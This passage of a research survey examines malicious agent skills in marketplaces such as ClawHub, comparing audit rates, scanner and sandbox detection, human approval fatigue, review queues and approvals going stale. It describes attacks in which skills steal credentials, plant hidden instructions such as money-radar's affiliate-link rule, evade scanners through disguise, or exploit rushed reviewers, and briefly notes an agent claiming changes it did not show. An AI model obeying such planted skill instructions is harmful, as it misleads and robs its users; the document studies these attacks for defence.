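The best-known figure comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), in which the security company Koi describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace in February 2026. Koi classed 341 of them (11.9%) as malicious, and one of its researchers checked every finding.

Of the 341 skills, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, or ClawHub's own program, with its name misspelt. Their documentation looked professional but told the user to install other software first, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload skills, according to The Hacker News.

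Without the campaign, Koi's count would be six malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%. The 11.9% therefore largely reflects the activity of one group of attackers. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, a little under 8%.

*ClawdPwned*, an audit published through the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, gives a much lower figure for the same marketplace. It checked 2,556 ClawHub skills against OWASP's list of the main risks in language model applications and classified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious.

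Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, went further and ran the skills they suspected. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords inside, and 762 behaved in ways that warranted a closer look. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. This is a minimum, because they never ran the other 94,093 skills and stopped each test after 60 seconds.

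Other studies count vulnerable skills as well as malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from the same two marketplaces in December 2025. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk's ToxicSkills study, which found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, and less serious flaws in many more.

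The largest ClawHub count, in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), uses the marketplace's own verdicts. In a snapshot of 67,453 skills taken on 31 May 2026, ClawScan, the marketplace's language model reviewer, had rated 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious.

| Study | Marketplace and date | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by a test run and by hand | 0.16% |
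| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 2026 | 67,453 | Malicious verdict | 0.3% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, early 2026 | 3,984 | Critical flaw | 13.4% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 2026 | 67,453 | Suspicious verdict | 37.8% |

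### Why the rates are so far apart

A malicious skill is written to do harm, such as a weather skill Koi found that sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, such as a password written into its text. A suspicious skill contains something that a scanner flags as a possible sign of harm, and it may be malicious, vulnerable or harmless.

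*Agent Skills in the Wild* groups all three under "vulnerability" because its detector can't reliably separate them. A skill counts as vulnerable even if its only fault is installing a package without specifying an exact version. Skills for security testing had the highest rate of vulnerability, at 67.4%, partly because such tools have to do alarming things.

The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, several of the same researchers and Liu studied the same two marketplaces and confirmed that 0.16% of skills were malicious, about a thirtieth of the earlier share. The marketplaces had grown in between, and the later method missed some malicious skills, but a gap this large suggests that most of the severe patterns were in skills whose authors meant no harm.

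Headlines can make the difference even less clear. The title of Snyk's report gives 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is 36.8% of its sample. Holzbauer and colleagues give the same percentage for skills with less serious problems, such as hard-coded keys. Someone who read only the title would think malware was three times as common as Koi found.

Even deciding whether a skill is malicious takes some judgement. One of the skills that *ClawdPwned* lists as likely malicious collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. A shopping agent needs card details, so another auditor might call the skill reckless rather than malicious. Another skill on the list manipulates votes on Reddit, which may be what its user wants. A marketplace has good reason to remove it anyway, but a scanner that checks only for harm to the user would not flag it.

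Timing probably explains part of the difference between Koi and *ClawdPwned*, since ClawHub may have removed many of the campaign's skills between the two audits. The current rate matters most for a gate, and a single campaign can change it within days.

### How scanners compare with each other and with people

Scanners seldom flag the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

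Koc and colleagues found much the same on ClawHub, where 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners. They attribute this to what each scanner looks for. VirusTotal, which searches files for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and powers, flagged only 14 of those but 19,209 of the 25,504 that ClawScan judged suspicious. The explanation is plausible, although they all work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it gives its verdict, so these figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy.

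Measuring accuracy requires people to read the skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two annotators with security experience read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scan results. The annotators decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that warranted human review, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills:

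| Scanner | Flags that people agreed with | Skills of concern that it flagged | Other skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Fixed patterns | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The language model found the most skills that people would have held, but it still missed about four in ten of them. Fixed patterns caused few false alarms but missed nearly four in five. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, people would have sent 24% for review. The pool contained only skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

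Pandey and colleagues got a more reassuring result from their own scanner. They read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had rated benign, and found no missed threats. Given the sample's size, up to about 2% of the skills rated benign could still be threats. But Pandey and colleagues were looking for malicious intent, while Xiong and Zhang's annotators also counted concerns such as privacy and money. So a clean scan can be fairly good evidence that a skill isn't malware but weak evidence that its owner would approve of everything in it.

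False alarms tend to involve useful skills. In *MalSkills* (2026), which tests a detector of the same name, the false alarms clustered in harmless skills that install software, configure a machine, run scheduled jobs or collect data from websites. People install skills largely to automate this kind of work, so a strict approval gate will hold many of the skills they most want.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off on a larger scale, in a test set of 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Detectors trained on examples caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged many harmless ones of a kind not included in those examples. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills.

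Test sets made up mostly of malicious skills can make a scanner's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. About 77% of the skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* are malicious, so a program that flagged every skill would be right about 77% of the time on that test set, but only 1.9% of the time in a marketplace where 1.9% of skills are malicious.

### Reading the code around a skill

A skill that restarts servers and reads login keys looks alarming on its own but ordinary inside a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many scanner flags remain once someone considers the surrounding project.

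The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language model analysis had flagged as risky, each paired with the GitHub repository it came from. They were able to download 2,887 of these. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and a few of its code files, at a cost of about one cent per skill. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

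The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. It probably underestimates how many were malicious, because a pair counted as suspicious only if the repository itself looked bad, so a malicious skill slipped into an honest project could pass. In 121 pairs, the skill had little connection to its repository or the repository was small and new, but that alone didn't count against the pair.

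Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. Because the sample was so small, up to about 15% of the full set could be harmful. An attacker can also write a repository to match the skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge.

The test left out ClawHub, the marketplace where ClawHavoc took place, because skills there have no linked GitHub repository. Agent-written skills usually don't have one either, though a reviewer could use the conversation that a skill came from in much the same way.

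Even with these limits, the result is strong evidence that most alarms from skills.sh and similar catalogues are false. A gate could use the surrounding code to decide which held skills a person reviews first, and show that code beside each skill. Releasing skills automatically on this basis would be riskier, because the check has been tested very little against attackers who know about it.

### Malicious skills that passed screening

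After the first reports of malware, ClawHub began to screen skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that had got through this screening, and between February and May 2026 it found five that users could still download. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

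Three of the five delivered conventional malware. Two of these claimed to help people trade on TradingView and used the same kind of fake installation step as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. This is more worrying than missing a new trick, because more than 300 skills on the same marketplace had already used this approach.

The other two had no malware in the usual sense. One, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and currency exchanges. It told the agent to fetch a list of links that earned its publisher a commission and always use them. The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could then buy first at the lowest price.

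A virus scanner has nothing to detect in money-radar, because fetching a list and recommending a product are both normal actions. The harm is that the user mistakes paid promotion for advice. A person who read the skill's instructions would have a good chance of noticing the rule about links, so human review is better suited to this skill than to the malware.

Unit 42's five cases show that a skill could pass ClawHub's screening and still be malicious, even when the kind of attack was already well known. They don't give a miss rate, which would require knowing how many malicious skills the screening had stopped.

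### Running a skill and following its data

Disguise is another reason not to rely on reading files. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, found that disguised versions of malicious skills often passed existing scanners. They propose a system called SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by what it does:

1. An AI agent runs the skill in an isolated Linux environment.
2. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate returns a marker instead. The real secret never enters the test.
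3. SkillDetonate tracks where the marker goes. If a program reads marked data and then writes a file, that file counts as marked too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data.
4. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, the agent receives those as well.
5. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data leaves for an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

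Suppose one skill reads the user's login key to connect to the company's backup server, and another reads the same key and sends it to a stranger. A scanner that searches for the name of the key file would flag both. SkillDetonate can tell them apart, as long as someone has added the backup server to the list of approved addresses.

SkillDetonate keeps false alarms down by following the data. When Ji and colleagues switched off this tracking, detection hardly changed, but the share of harmless skills flagged rose from 2% to 16%.

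With all its features on, SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of attacks in SkillJect, a synthetic test set. It detected 87.3% of real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), which checked its attacks by running them.

SkillDetonate's 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless skills, which were apparently three versions of each of 50 originals. The true rate could be well under 1% or close to 6%. All of the harmless skills came from the synthetic set, so nobody yet knows how often SkillDetonate would flag ordinary marketplace skills.

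The 87% detection rate is for 622 of the collection's 703 real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce those attacks on a single Linux machine. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%. Much of the ClawHavoc malware was for Macs and can't run in a Linux test, so a company whose staff use Macs would need a Mac version.

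In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. A different agent might obey the same instruction on a user's machine. In other cases the attacker's server had gone offline, or the skill needed an account that the test didn't provide. SkillDetonate would probably also pass money-radar, whose biased recommendations needn't involve any secret data or forbidden files.

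Cisco's simpler pattern scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real malicious skills in their original form, catching 98.6% of them compared with 87.6%. This may be because real attacks are often similar. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and a scanner can score very well on a collection like that by recognising a few large campaigns.

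It makes sense to use both the pattern scanner and SkillDetonate. The scanner takes about 21 seconds per skill and can filter out the obvious cases first. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, or roughly 42 hours of machine time for 1,000 skills, which a company can spread over several machines. But SkillDetonate should also test skills that the scanner passes, because any disguised attacks would be among them.

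### How many held skills would be malicious

A detection rate of 87% with 2% false positives sounds as if nearly every held skill would be malicious. Whether that is so depends on how common malicious skills are to begin with. If a share *m* of incoming skills is malicious, the scanner detects a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the malicious share of the held skills is

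*m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*).

Suppose a company receives 1,000 skills, of which 1.9% are malicious, as in *ClawdPwned*. The scanner holds about 16.5 of the 19 malicious skills and 19.6 of the 981 harmless ones, so fewer than half of the 36 held skills are malicious. At Koi's rate of 11.9%, the scanner holds 121 skills, and 85% of them are malicious.

| Share malicious | Skills held, out of 1,000 | Malicious skills among those held | Malicious skills let through |
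|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 21 | 1.4 (7%) | 0.2 |
| 1.9% | 36 | 16.5 (46%) | 2.5 |
| 11.9% | 121 | 103.5 (85%) | 15.5 |

This is only an illustration, because the rates come from separate tests on different skills, but it shows that reviewers need to know the background rate to judge a hold. At 0.16%, a reviewer would see about 20 harmless skills for one or two malicious ones, and could easily start to assume that every held skill is fine. That assumption would be disastrous during a campaign like ClawHavoc. Whoever runs the gate should track the share of recently held skills that turned out to be malicious, and tell reviewers when it changes.

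With these detection and false-positive rates, most held skills are harmless when fewer than about 2.2% of incoming skills are malicious. The false-positive rate then affects the reviewers' workload far more than the detection rate. At 1.9% malicious, improving detection from 87% to 97% adds only two skills to the queue. If the false-positive rate were 6% instead of 2%, the gate would hold 75 skills, about one in five of them malicious. At 16%, the rate without data tracking, it would hold 173, fewer than one in ten of them malicious.

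Real queues can be much longer than this. A gate that held every skill with a suspicious or malicious verdict on ClawHub in May would have held 381 of every 1,000. If 1.9% of those 1,000 skills were malicious and the gate held them all, 95% of the held skills would be harmless.

Detection matters more for the skills that nobody reviews. In the illustration, a skill that passes the scanner has a 1 in 390 chance of being malicious at the 1.9% rate, and 1 in 57 at Koi's rate. Both are higher than the 1 in 500 chance at which review became worthwhile in the earlier cost example. By that standard, the company should review even the skills that passed, which would defeat the purpose of the scanner.

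The company can avoid this by using a sandbox, which raised the threshold to 1 in 20 in that example. At either rate, the chance that a skill that passes is malicious is well below that threshold. The company could also take skills only from sources where malice is rare. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, one that passes has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious.

How quickly a reviewer can judge a held skill depends heavily on the kind of evidence provided. Many harmless skills can use the network, so a reviewer told only that a skill can do this has to read the whole skill to find out whether it matters. A record that the skill read a login key and sent it to an unfamiliar address takes much less time to judge.

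## How well do people review, and what does waiting cost?

A scanner that holds 87% of malicious skills for review achieves little if the reviewer approves nearly everything. People do approve nearly everything agents ask for, although most of the evidence is about single commands rather than skills held for approval.

### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

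Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

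Anthropic published this test to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, so real users might take more care. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may also differ from those who don't.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people much more alert. In one part of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of the 18 actions a simulated assistant tried to take during a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. But each person saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and many concerned money or private messages. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes.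 For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have welcomed, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

People's own accounts of their reviewing are more favorable than the results of Anthropic's test. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

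Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the automated checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too generic to expose the problem. Someone reviewing a draft skill after a clean scan is in much the same position.

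### Approving a command and approving a skill

None of these studies involved people judging skills held for approval, so none shows how many bad skills a reviewer would catch. Xiong and Zhang's two annotators read skills, but their judgements were the standard for measuring scanners, and nobody tested the annotators.

Skills are harder to judge than commands in some ways, because the reviewer has to imagine the later tasks a skill may affect. Reviewers of commands rely heavily on whether the request fits the current task. About two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit. A new skill often has no current task to compare it with.

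In other ways, reviewing a draft skill is easier than reviewing a command. A reviewer can read the draft at a quiet moment, and there should be far fewer drafts than commands. People also seem to engage more with longer proposals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A draft skill resembles a plan, since both describe how the agent intends to work. However, someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, so the 39% suggests that people would notice an unhelpful skill but is weaker evidence that they would spot a hidden instruction.

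Older evidence from phones bears more directly on the decision to install something. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then displayed before each installation. In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about such lists but skipped this one, and ten had never noticed them.

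Many users also misunderstood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Even those who had looked at the list during their last installation got only 30% of their answers right, compared with 19% for the rest.

These figures come from phone users in 2011, and the researchers watched so few people that the true share who looked could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The list appeared after users had pressed "Download", and they could only accept everything or cancel. An employee whose job includes checking skills has more reason to read them, but a home user who clicks through to install a marketplace skill is in nearly the same situation as the people in this study.

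### How false alarms wear reviewers down

Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to something that keeps appearing without consequence. Three of the ten people who skipped the Android list used to read such lists but had stopped. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue."

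False alarms contribute to this because they make reading seem pointless. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each skill held by the scanner in the earlier illustration. At Koi's malware rate of 11.9%, the reviewer would come across a malicious skill about every 12 minutes. At the lowest rate, 0.16%, it would take about two and a half hours. If one in 500 agent-written drafts is harmful and each takes five minutes to review, the reviewer would read for more than 40 hours between harmful ones. Someone who approved every draft unread would be right 499 times out of 500 and would probably hear about the mistake much later, if at all.

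If a gate holds a share *d* of malicious skills and its reviewer refuses a share *r* of those, it stops *d* × *r* of all malicious skills. A gate that holds 87% of them stops 52% with a reviewer as alert as Yan's participants, and 12% with a reviewer like Anthropic's testers. Neither refusal rate was measured on skills, and a reviewer who knows that a scanner objected will probably do better than the testers did. Still, a better scanner can't make up for an inattentive reviewer, because even a gate that held every malicious skill would stop only the share *r* that the reviewer refuses.

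Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In the earlier example, a $20 review that always prevented a $10,000 loss was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 1 in 500. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of harmful skills, the threshold becomes *c*/(*r* × *L*), which is about 1 in 300 with Yan's figure and about 1 in 70 with Anthropic's. Many skills that seem to justify a review would then not be worth reviewing.

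### Which remedies help

The evidence is mixed on whether people review better when they get fewer requests. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test suggests that too many requests wear people down, so cutting the number should help. In Yan's experiment, however, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and asked a second group of participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had answered every prompt.

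A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the prompts to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the reason isn't clear. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected. Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week.

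Better explanations help when an approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A skill's one-line description can also hide what the skill will do.

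But Yan's prompts explained each action, including the recipient or amount, and people still approved 40% of the unrequested ones when they decided on every action. A visible failure may work better than an explanation, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed one. For a draft skill, the reviewer could see a failed test run beside the text, which would give them a specific problem to investigate.

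Batching means collecting drafts to review together. It avoids interruptions and makes duplicates easier to spot, and a reviewer can set aside an hour instead of fitting reviews in between other jobs. The last drafts in a long batch may get the least attention. Batches of perhaps ten, with no button to approve them all at once, would keep most of the benefit. That size is a guess, because the tests of prompts didn't compare batch sizes.

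When a draft changes an existing skill, a diff reduces how much the reviewer has to read. About three-quarters of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they check an agent's changes by hand, and one participant steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't display the changes. Reviewers still have to read the diff carefully, though, and software teams, which have long reviewed code through diffs, approve many changes without comment.

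Two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad skills would together catch 84% if their mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because two people who see the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, and either may relax because the other is also checking. Each should therefore decide before seeing the other's answer. A second review doubles the reviewers' work, so it makes sense mainly for skills that can make payments, handle passwords or reach many agents.

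The second reviewer could also be a program. In Anthropic's test, auto mode judged the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone blocked 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have blocked 89.6%, so human review added only 0.6 percentage points. But the test included only clearly dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how well people judge whether a skill is what its owner wants.

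In the Android study, six of the 25 people interviewed had learned about an app's permissions from reviews, mostly ones other users had written. This suggests an easier way to share effort within a company. One employee who reads a skill thoroughly could leave a short note on what it does and what looked odd, and later reviewers could start from that. The note should name the exact version, because otherwise reviewers may feel reassured about text that its author never saw.

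### When the queue outgrows the reviewer

Suppose *n* agents each produce *k* drafts a day, each review takes *m* minutes, and reviewers have *H* minutes a day in total. The queue grows without end if

*n* × *k* × *m* > *H*.

Take a company where each agent produces three drafts per working day, a careful review takes five minutes, and one employee can spend four hours a day on reviews. That employee can review 48 drafts a day.

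| Agents | Drafts per day | Share of review time needed | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 50% | Averages 1 draft |
| 12 | 36 | 75% | Averages 3 drafts |
| 15 | 45 | 94% | Averages 15 drafts |
| 20 | 60 | 125% | Grows by 12 drafts a day |

The averages include the draft under review and come from a standard queueing formula, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the available review time that drafts take up. The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random and that review times vary. Going from 12 agents to 15 adds a quarter to the work but makes the average queue five times as long, because the reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

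With 20 agents, 240 drafts are waiting after 20 working days, and a new draft waits a week for review. A shared queue capped at 50 drafts, like OpenClaw's, would fill in just over four days. Two reviewers splitting the drafts between them could keep up with as many as 32 agents.

A reviewer could also shrink the queue by reading faster. At three minutes a draft, one employee could easily keep up with 20 agents, so a short queue may mean only that the reviewer has started to skim.

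In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

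The company kept up mostly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for written comments, and most of the extra load went into silent approvals.

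This didn't visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and fixes soon after merging did not become more common. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and that one company with unlimited AI budgets isn't typical. Reviewers who approve without comment may also have read the code carefully. Still, the company cut back on human review without an obvious disaster, which is a reasonable argument against reviewing everything. The result is less reassuring for skills, because a faulty skill may keep making an agent's work slightly worse without anyone tracing the problem to it.

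Other evidence on code points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, does not support the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of having too many reviews. The survey can't establish cause, since teams with too much to review may be the most likely to adopt AI tools.

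### What a waiting skill is worth

The harm from delaying a skill depends on how much it would have helped. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work, using 18 combinations of model and agent program. Skills curated by experts raised the average share of tasks completed from 33.9% to 50.5%, about one extra task in six. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have already learned more of the methods.

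On three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks:

| Agent program and model | No skills | Expert-curated skills | Skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The agents did worse with skills they had written than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. In other cases the skill was wrong but written confidently. *SoK* (2026) reports a much smaller loss, 1.3 points, on an earlier edition of the test.

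If a skill raises the completion rate by *g* and the agent would have used it *u* times a day, a wait of *w* days means *g* × *u* × *w* fewer completed tasks. For an expert-curated skill with the average gain of 16.6 points, used twice a day, a three-day wait means about one fewer completed task. For an agent-written skill that lowers the rate by 8.1 points, used just as often, the same wait means about half a task more.

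SkillsBench tested skills that agents wrote before doing the work, so its results are weaker evidence for holding the lessons that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent save afterwards, when it is clearer which steps failed. *Skill∞* (2026) tests a method that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, its optimised skills reached 60.7%, against 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skill and 42.9% for skills that the agent simply wrote. Agents can therefore produce valuable skills, at least with a method built for the purpose. A lesson saved after one conversation has had much less testing and could fall anywhere in this range.

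Testing a draft may be the most useful thing to do with it while it waits. A program could run a few past tasks in a sandbox, with and without the draft, and attach both results for the reviewer. Drafts that make no difference could move to the bottom of the queue or be removed, so the reviewer would spend time on the ones worth having. Even expert-curated skills need this check. In the earlier edition of SkillsBench, they lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks, and the largest drop, 39.3 points, came on tasks that the model already handled well without help.

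Approving too many skills can also make an agent perform worse. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that curated skills help substantially less when the agent has to choose which to load and when irrelevant skills are also available. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research on larger collections in which agents failed partly because they picked the wrong skill. Rejecting a harmless but mediocre draft may therefore improve the agent's other work. Li and colleagues found that skills with at most three modules did better than larger bundles, and shorter skills also take less time to review.

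### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

An agent that asks for a marketplace skill halfway through a job can lose far more time than one saving a lesson. If it stops at 7 p.m. and the reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., it loses 14 hours, and any work that depends on the result is late too. A participant in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster", but on a long job a single unanswered request can be worse than many that are answered quickly.

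Requests from stopped agents should not share a queue with lessons, because a stopped agent could then wait behind 40 lessons that nobody needs this week. A company could review lessons in a weekly batch and send requests from stopped agents to whoever is on duty. A repair to a faulty skill already in use should also go to whoever is on duty.

However, people are also more likely to review urgent requests badly. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they check less when in a hurry. An attacker could exploit this by making a malicious skill look necessary for an urgent job.

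It is better if the agent can keep working while a request waits. In SkillsBench, agents without skills still completed about two-thirds as many tasks as agents with them, so the agent can often try the job without the new skill. Similarly, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the job needs the skill, the agent could use it in a sandbox with copies of the files and no network access, and the reviewer could approve the skill and its results together in the morning.

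## Does an approval still fit what runs later?

Even a perfect review covers only what the reviewer saw at the time of approval, but the agent may use the skill for months afterwards. In that time, the skill's author can publish an update, the packages that its scripts use can change, and so can any web page that the skill tells the agent to read.

Suppose a company approves version 1.2 of a skill called travel-expenses on 3 March. The skill reads receipts, converts foreign amounts with a short Python script and fills in a claim form. The script uses a currency library without fixing its version, and SKILL.md tells the agent to look up the current daily allowances on a public web page. Then three things change:

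- On 10 March, the library's maintainers publish a new release.
- On 17 March, someone rewrites the allowances page.
- On 24 March, the skill's author publishes version 1.3, which adds a step that uploads every receipt to an archive service.

Let *F*(*t*) be the skill's files at time *t*, *D*(*t*) the packages its scripts load, and *W*(*t*) the web pages that the agent reads because of it. An approval given at time 0 fits a later run only if

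*F*(*t*) = *F*(0), *D*(*t*) = *D*(0) and *W*(*t*) = *W*(0).

By the end of March, all three conditions could have failed for travel-expenses. Most of the available defences check only the files.

### Tying an approval to exact files

The usual defence is to store the skill's fingerprint with the approval. The gate later computes the fingerprint again, and if the two differ, the approval no longer applies. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* describes this check for the company's scanning product. Under such a check, version 1.3 of travel-expenses would go back to a reviewer. Under DefenseClaw, whose allow list identifies skills by name, the old approval might carry over to the new version.

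In Palo Alto Networks' product, a trusted skill also passes every later scan, whatever the scanner finds. This is useful when the user has marked a skill as trusted to silence a false alarm. But suppose an updated scanner detects a hidden instruction that was already there when the user trusted the skill. Because the files haven't changed, the skill keeps passing until somebody removes the trust by hand. An approval that covered only the findings the reviewer accepted would be safer, because a new finding would prompt another review.

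Moltis, another agent program, automatically withdraws trust from skills when their source changes. According to Moltis' *Third-Party Skills Security*, a marketplace skill can be installed, trusted or enabled, and users must mark it as reviewed before they can enable it. At installation, Moltis records the commit, an identifier for one exact state of a Git repository. If the local copy later moves to a different commit, Moltis disables every skill from that repository, marks the source as changed, and blocks users from enabling the skills until someone trusts them again.

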